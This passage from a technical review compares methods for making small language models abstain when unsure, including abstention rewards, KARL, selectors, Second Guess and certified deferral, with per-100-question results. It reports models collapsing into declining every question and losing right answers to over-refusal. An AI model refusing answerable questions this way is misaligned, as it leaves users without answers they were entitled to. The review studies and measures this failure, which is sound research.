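| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

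When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, never abstaining is sensible, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. With the reward at 0.3, Granite declined every question, which earns 0.30 points per question. The version trained at 0 would have earned about 0.32 under the same reward, so declining everything wasn't clearly the best policy available to Granite, and the training seems to have got stuck on it.

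Qwen kept answering, but with a reward of 0.3 it gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer right ones per 100 questions, which raised its selective accuracy from 71% to 82%. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. With a reward of 0, it lost about 10 right answers and avoided almost no wrong ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each of these figures could be off by 9 or 10 points. Granite's collapse is far too large to be sampling error, but the differences between neighbouring rows for Qwen may be.

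Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that almost never occurs, and Granite rarely abstained on free-response mathematics problems. Before training, it said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, although the prompt invited it to. The method sampled eight replies to each problem, so only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25, Granite never abstained, though its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

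Jha and colleagues therefore tried a warm-up, fine-tuning the model on some "I don't know" answers before the reinforcement learning. One version used "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the training questions, and another used it for the questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. On the mathematics problems, the random version got 35% right and 26% wrong, while the R-Tuning version got 21% right and 34% wrong. But the R-Tuning labels had made the model abstain about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began, and the random labels about 30%. The difference in results may therefore reflect the number of "I don't know" labels more than which questions got them.

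Neither warm-up looks like a good alternative to the model that never abstained. The random warm-up gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems than that model, but also 31 fewer right ones. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did about four times as much harm as a right answer did good.

### The abstention trap and KARL

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a reply becomes more likely if it scores above its group's average. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and two abstentions, each with a reward of 0. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions become more likely. The same happens in any group that has both wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, as long as the reward for abstaining is even slightly higher than the reward for an error.

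Gao and colleagues found that, of the groups that could affect abstention, these were the most common early in training for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models learned to abstain before they had explored which questions they could answer. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, so the model can learn nothing more from comparing them. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. With the smallest of three batch sizes, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention. The same process may explain Granite's collapse.

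Their method, KARL, sets the reward separately for each question:

- If at least one reply in the group is right, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention loses 1.
- If no reply is right, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages the model to attempt an answer. In the second, all the questions use the KARL reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions. When all the first-stage questions used the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reinforce.

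| Llama 3.1 8B on NQ (%) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 41 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 18.4 | 56.8 | 57 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 56 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 75 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 72 |

KARL gave 38.6 fewer wrong answers and 4 more right ones per 100 questions than the untrained model. Training on NQ improves the answers anyway, so this comparison can hide right answers lost to abstention. Compared with the model rewarded only for right answers, KARL gave 27 fewer wrong answers but also 13.6 fewer right ones, which is still a good exchange for most purposes. On Qwen 2.5 7B, KARL avoided 20.3 wrong answers and gained 3.3 right ones, though 48% of the answers that Qwen still gave were wrong.

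KARL also gives the developer less control over how cautious the model is. Its rule penalizes abstention if even one reply in the group is right. Suppose a group has eight replies and the other seven are all attempts, each right with probability $p$. Abstaining then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever $p > (1-p)^7$, or when $p$ is above about 20%. An app that needs answers to be at least 75% likely to be right needs a much higher threshold. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, which matches the 75% threshold, the fixed rewards score 0.4 points per 100 questions on NQ and KARL scores −7.4.

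### Rewarding agreement among replies

An and Xu use repeated asking during training. The model answers each training question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". A separate program then groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a confidence reward for labelling an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, or "unsure" if its group is smaller. If six answers call Schlingensief a theatre director, three an architect and one a painter, the model should label the first six "sure" and the other four "unsure". The trained model needs to answer a question only once, and "unsure" counts as an abstention.

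This semantic-confidence reward doesn't require a correct answer to compare with. But without a second reward for accuracy, the model ended up abstaining on almost every question, because low-confidence wrong answers marked "unsure" still earned the confidence reward. Like the repair for Apple's model, the confidence reward also can't detect an error that the model repeats, so only the accuracy reward counts against such errors.

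Training on fill-in-the-blank facts lowered Llama 3 8B's share of right answers from 68.4% to 61.7% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, and from 37.1% to 21.7% on NQ. An and Xu report combined scores for answering and abstaining instead of error rates, but these scores imply that wrong answers fell from 32% to at most about 19% on TriviaQA, and from 63% to at most about 23% on NQ. For every 100 TriviaQA questions, the method therefore avoided at least 12 wrong answers but lost about 7 right ones.

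### Teaching the admission of ignorance without particular facts

All these methods tie abstention to facts that a particular model lacks. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, tried to teach abstention independently of such gaps, using questions about things that don't exist. They invented terms such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" and kept 676 that appeared neither in three search engines nor in a large collection of training text. Some training questions pair an invented term with a real one, and the target answer explains the real term and says that the other is unknown. Other questions concern only real terms, which the target answers explain.

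They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. About 13% of the training examples came from the new set, and a control run used the same number of ordinary examples instead. They repeated this with 100 combinations of training settings, for 800 runs in all, so a lucky choice of settings can't explain the results.

On a test with new invented terms from other subjects, the median score rose by about 25 points for Gemma but only by 0.2 to 1.2 points for Llama. At least half of the trained Gemma models beat Llama 3.1 405B, whose 20.7% was the highest score among 15 untrained models. Results for the two small models differed so much that a developer can't assume the method will work on a third.

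The models didn't become noticeably more reluctant to discuss real terms. The share of replies in which they said they lacked information about a real term rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but the share that ignored the terms altogether fell by 1.7 to 5.2 points. Overall, they gave a substantive answer slightly more often than the control models did.

### Learning to abstain or learning to select answers

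A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The model exceeds the size limit for a small language model, but their method would also fit smaller ones.

For the first approach, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain depending on a threshold stated in the prompt. For the second, they collected 8,000 of the original model's answers and trained a modified copy of the model, the selector, to predict which were right. They used another 500 questions to convert the selector's scores into realistic probabilities. The system then showed an answer only if its probability of being right exceeded the threshold.

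They also included a filter that needs fewer resources and no trained selector. It prompts the original model to judge whether its own answer is correct and calibrates the result on the same 500 questions. The table averages the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| TriviaQA, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
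| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Original model's check, calibrated | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The selector gave about 11 more right answers than the filter, which needs less compute, for the same number of wrong ones. Much of that gain comes from the stricter threshold, where the filter showed only 2 of 2,000 answers. At the looser threshold of 0.65, both showed about 40% of their answers, and 16% of those the selector showed were wrong, compared with 23% for the filter.

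The reinforcement learning results varied too much between repeated runs to show that any variant was reliably better than another. Terven and colleagues point to one reason such training can miss the threshold. If all the sampled replies attempt an answer, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so their relative rewards don't change. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours and the three selector runs took 1.9 hours. However, each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000, so this isn't a fair general comparison of the two approaches.

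The same paper describes earlier experiments with two models of 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. A reward that depended on the threshold worked much better than one given only for right answers. But even with the better reward, both models scored slightly lower on TriviaQA and NQ, at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, than they would have by always declining to answer.

### Which gains carry over

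A developer can't train on every kind of question that users will ask, so a method's value depends on how well it works on new kinds. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on NQ but tested it on several other datasets. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Change per 100 questions (right / wrong) | R-Tuning | Fixed rewards | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −16.2 / −18.4 | −10.2 / −20.8 | −3.7 / −18.5 |
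| BioASQ (biomedicine) | −27.9 / −37.4 | −16.8 / −39.9 | +1.9 / −34.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | −71.4 / −16.1 | −9.8 / −8.0 | −1.7 / −7.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | Not reported | −10.9 / −15.1 | −1.8 / −7.4 |

KARL's gains carry over well, even to reasoning tasks that are very different from Google searches. The fixed rewards carry over less well, and on ARC-Challenge they removed more right answers than wrong ones. The semantic-confidence reward remained effective on TriviaQA but was weaker on SciQ, where Llama 3 8B lost 13 right answers per 100 questions and avoided at least 12 wrong ones. Every question in these sets has a correct answer, so the results don't show whether the models would also reject a false premise or notice a missing detail.

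Training on invented terms has the opposite gap. Gemma learned to recognize new invented terms, but the trained models gained less than one point on FactScore, which checks individual facts in longer texts such as biographies. Fan and colleagues found that untrained models already abstain more readily on invented things than on obscure real ones. A model could therefore become very good at spotting invented terms such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" and still guess at facts about obscure real people, such as Schlingensief's occupation.

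Terven and colleagues show that a selector can still rank answers well on a new dataset even when its threshold is no longer reliable. On NQ, which it wasn't trained on, the selector ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79. But when it accepted only answers it rated above 85%, just 66% of them were right. Its average score was better than that of the filter that uses less compute, but worse than that of a program that never answered. Some answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently. Correcting the marks on a sample of 150 replies by hand brought the selector's average score closer to zero, but did not establish that it did better than never answering. A developer could keep such a selector for a new kind of question but would need new examples to recalibrate it.

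### Second Guess

Methods that leave the weights alone avoid the risk of damaging the model. The simplest is Second Guess, from the paper of that name by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, which works on multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question with its four options and record the answer.
2. Ask again with "I don't know" as a fifth option, in a random position.
3. If the model picks the same answer both times, show it. If it picks anything else the second time, abstain.

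Second Guess treats any change of answer as a sign of uncertainty, whether or not the model switches to "I don't know". This matters because small models rarely choose that option. In the trial of four small models on four sets of questions, Second Guess removed 322 of 644 wrong answers. The model had switched to "I don't know" in only 21 of those cases and to another option in the other 301.

The method also removed 149 of the 956 right answers, an over-refusal rate of 16%. Coverage fell to 71%, and selective accuracy rose from 60% to 71%. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts 1, the score rises from about 20 points per 100 questions to 30. If a wrong answer subtracts 3 points, the score rises from −61 to −10, which is still below the 0 points for declining every question.

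The benefit of Second Guess depends on how hard the questions are. Qwen3 4B got 86% of the common-sense questions right, and Second Guess removed 3 right answers and 3 wrong ones. On graduate-level questions, it removed 21 of Granite 2B's 41 right answers and 36 of its 59 wrong ones, and more than half of the remaining answers were wrong.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compare the methods by *composite risk*, the share of questions that a method either answers wrongly or declines even though the model's first answer was right. Second Guess lowered it from 40.3% to 29.4%. The next-best method, asking the model to verify its own answer, reached 32.6%, but that figure appears to leave out the right answers that the model withheld. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's listed risk with self-verification on the common-sense questions is 9%. Its published precision implies that it also withheld at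 least 22 of 80 right answers, so the risk should be at least 31%. Second Guess therefore probably leads by more than the paper reports.

The reason the method works is less clear. Inserting "I don't know" as a fifth option can also move the other options to different letters, and a model biased toward certain positions might change its answer for that reason alone. A control that only shuffled the four original options would show how much "I don't know" contributes. The method also needs adapting for free-form answers, where two replies can be worded differently but mean the same thing.

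### Certified deferral

A developer who uses Second Guess or the training methods can't know in advance how many of the remaining answers will be wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tried to add a guarantee. The model states a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, and the system passes the question to a person if the confidence is too low.

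To set the cutoff, the developer asks the model 200 questions with known answers. For each possible cutoff, the developer counts the answers above it and the errors among them, then uses a standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound, to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. The developer chooses the lowest cutoff whose limit is within the acceptable error rate, such as 20%. If no cutoff qualifies, the system defers every question.

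Trying many cutoffs makes it easier to find one that looks safe by luck, so the procedure demands stronger evidence for each. With 20 possible cutoffs and an overall confidence of 95%, the limit for a cutoff with no errors is

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{20}\right)^{1/n}.$$

To certify an error rate of 10%, the developer would need at least 57 answers above the cutoff with no errors. If the model answers all 200 questions, it can make at most 8 errors.

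The guarantee is that the true error rate among the answers shown stays within the limit in at least 95% of calibrations. It assumes that users' questions are independent of one another and come from the same source as the 200 test questions. It applies to the overall error rate, not to any particular answer.

Shen tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. In the version of TruthfulQA used, the correct option always came first, so Shen shuffled the options. Otherwise a model that always chose the first option would have got a perfect score and a certificate with it. At a limit of 20%, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified:

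| | Coverage | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B is a small language model, and it qualified mainly because it was already accurate. It got 12.1% of all questions wrong, so deferral lowered its error rate by little more than one percentage point.

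No combination qualified at a limit of 10%. Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge had too few calibration questions to qualify, although its error rate on new questions was below 10%. By a rough calculation, the developer would need about 2,000 questions to certify a rate of 8.1%. More questions wouldn't help most of the small models, because their stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47 to 0.58).

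Shen proves that recalibration can't fix this. Any formula that preserves the order of the confidence scores leaves the AUROC and the available combinations of coverage and error rate unchanged. A calibrated score is easier to interpret, but the system would still show the same answers first.

Another proof shows a limit of temperature scaling, a common correction that moves all confidence scores towards or away from 50% but can't move them across it. If a model always states more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling must exceed the gap between 50% and its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so temperature scaling couldn't lower its ECE below about 27.6 points, and it reached 28.3. Platt scaling, which can also shift the scores up or down, lowered the ECE to 6.0. The model's AUROC remained 0.48, so its confidence was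 now fairly accurate on average but still useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The methods side by side

The figures below come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. "Right answers lost" is the net fall in right answers as a share of the original model's right answers. It is a proxy for abstention over-refusal, but it can understate over-refusal in trained models, which may also have learned some new answers.

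| Method and test | Access needed | Extra computation | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Weights | Fine-tuning | 64% | 86% | 23% |
| Fixed rewards, Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Weights | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 91% | 14% |
| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Weights | Reinforcement learning in two stages | 77% | 89% | 5% |
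| Abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | Weights | Reinforcement learning | 58% | 82% | 27% |
| Semantic-confidence reward, Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Weights | Ten replies per training question | At most 81% | At least 76% | 10% |
| Invented terms, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B | Weights | Fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Selector, Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Weights | Training, then a check of each answer | 31% | 86% | At least 42% |
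| Second Guess, four models, four tests | Text only | One more query per question | 71% | 71% | 16% |
| Certified deferral, Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | Text only | 200 calibration questions | 93% | 89% | 5% |

KARL has the best record for a developer who can retrain the model and doesn't need a particular error rate. For strict requirements, a selector is easier to adjust because the developer can change its threshold without retraining it. A developer who can see only the model's text can use Second Guess for multiple-choice questions. The certified deferral row shows the only small model for which that procedure succeeded. For the others, it would defer everything.

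### Effects on safety refusals and sycophancy

Only Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, in the trial with invented terms, reported a safety score. They measured how safely the models responded to the hazardous prompts in the AILuminate benchmark. The median score fell by 1.9 points for base Llama and 2.3 for base Gemma. The instruction-tuned versions lost about half a point, which wasn't statistically significant.

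The researchers suggest that the new examples taught the models to decline when uncertain and to help fully otherwise. Because the examples included no safety refusals, a model may then help with a harmful request when it is certain about the subject. Adding training data such as FalseReject's might counteract this, but none of these trials included it. The researchers also found that the internal direction for uncertainty was almost perpendicular to the one for harmfulness, with a similarity of about 0.01 to 0.02, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This is some evidence that abstention and safety refusal rely on different signals. But the researchers didn't strengthen one direction and measure the other behaviour, so the finding doesn't settle whether the two behaviours share a mechanism.

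No trial appears to have measured sycophancy or safety over-refusal of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The lack of sycophancy tests is a particular concern because De Marez and colleagues conjecture that making a model less overconfident could make it easier to talk out of a right answer. Models trained with KARL or the semantic-confidence reward would be good candidates for sycophancy tests, since both methods change how readily a small model commits to an answer.

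The methods that don't change the weights need it too. If a user adds "he was a painter, wasn't he?", both of the prompts in Second Guess would contain the suggestion, and the model might agree with it twice, which would count as a stable answer. A certificate based on neutral questions wouldn't cover such a prompt either, because the remark makes it a different kind of question from the 200 the developer used for calibration.
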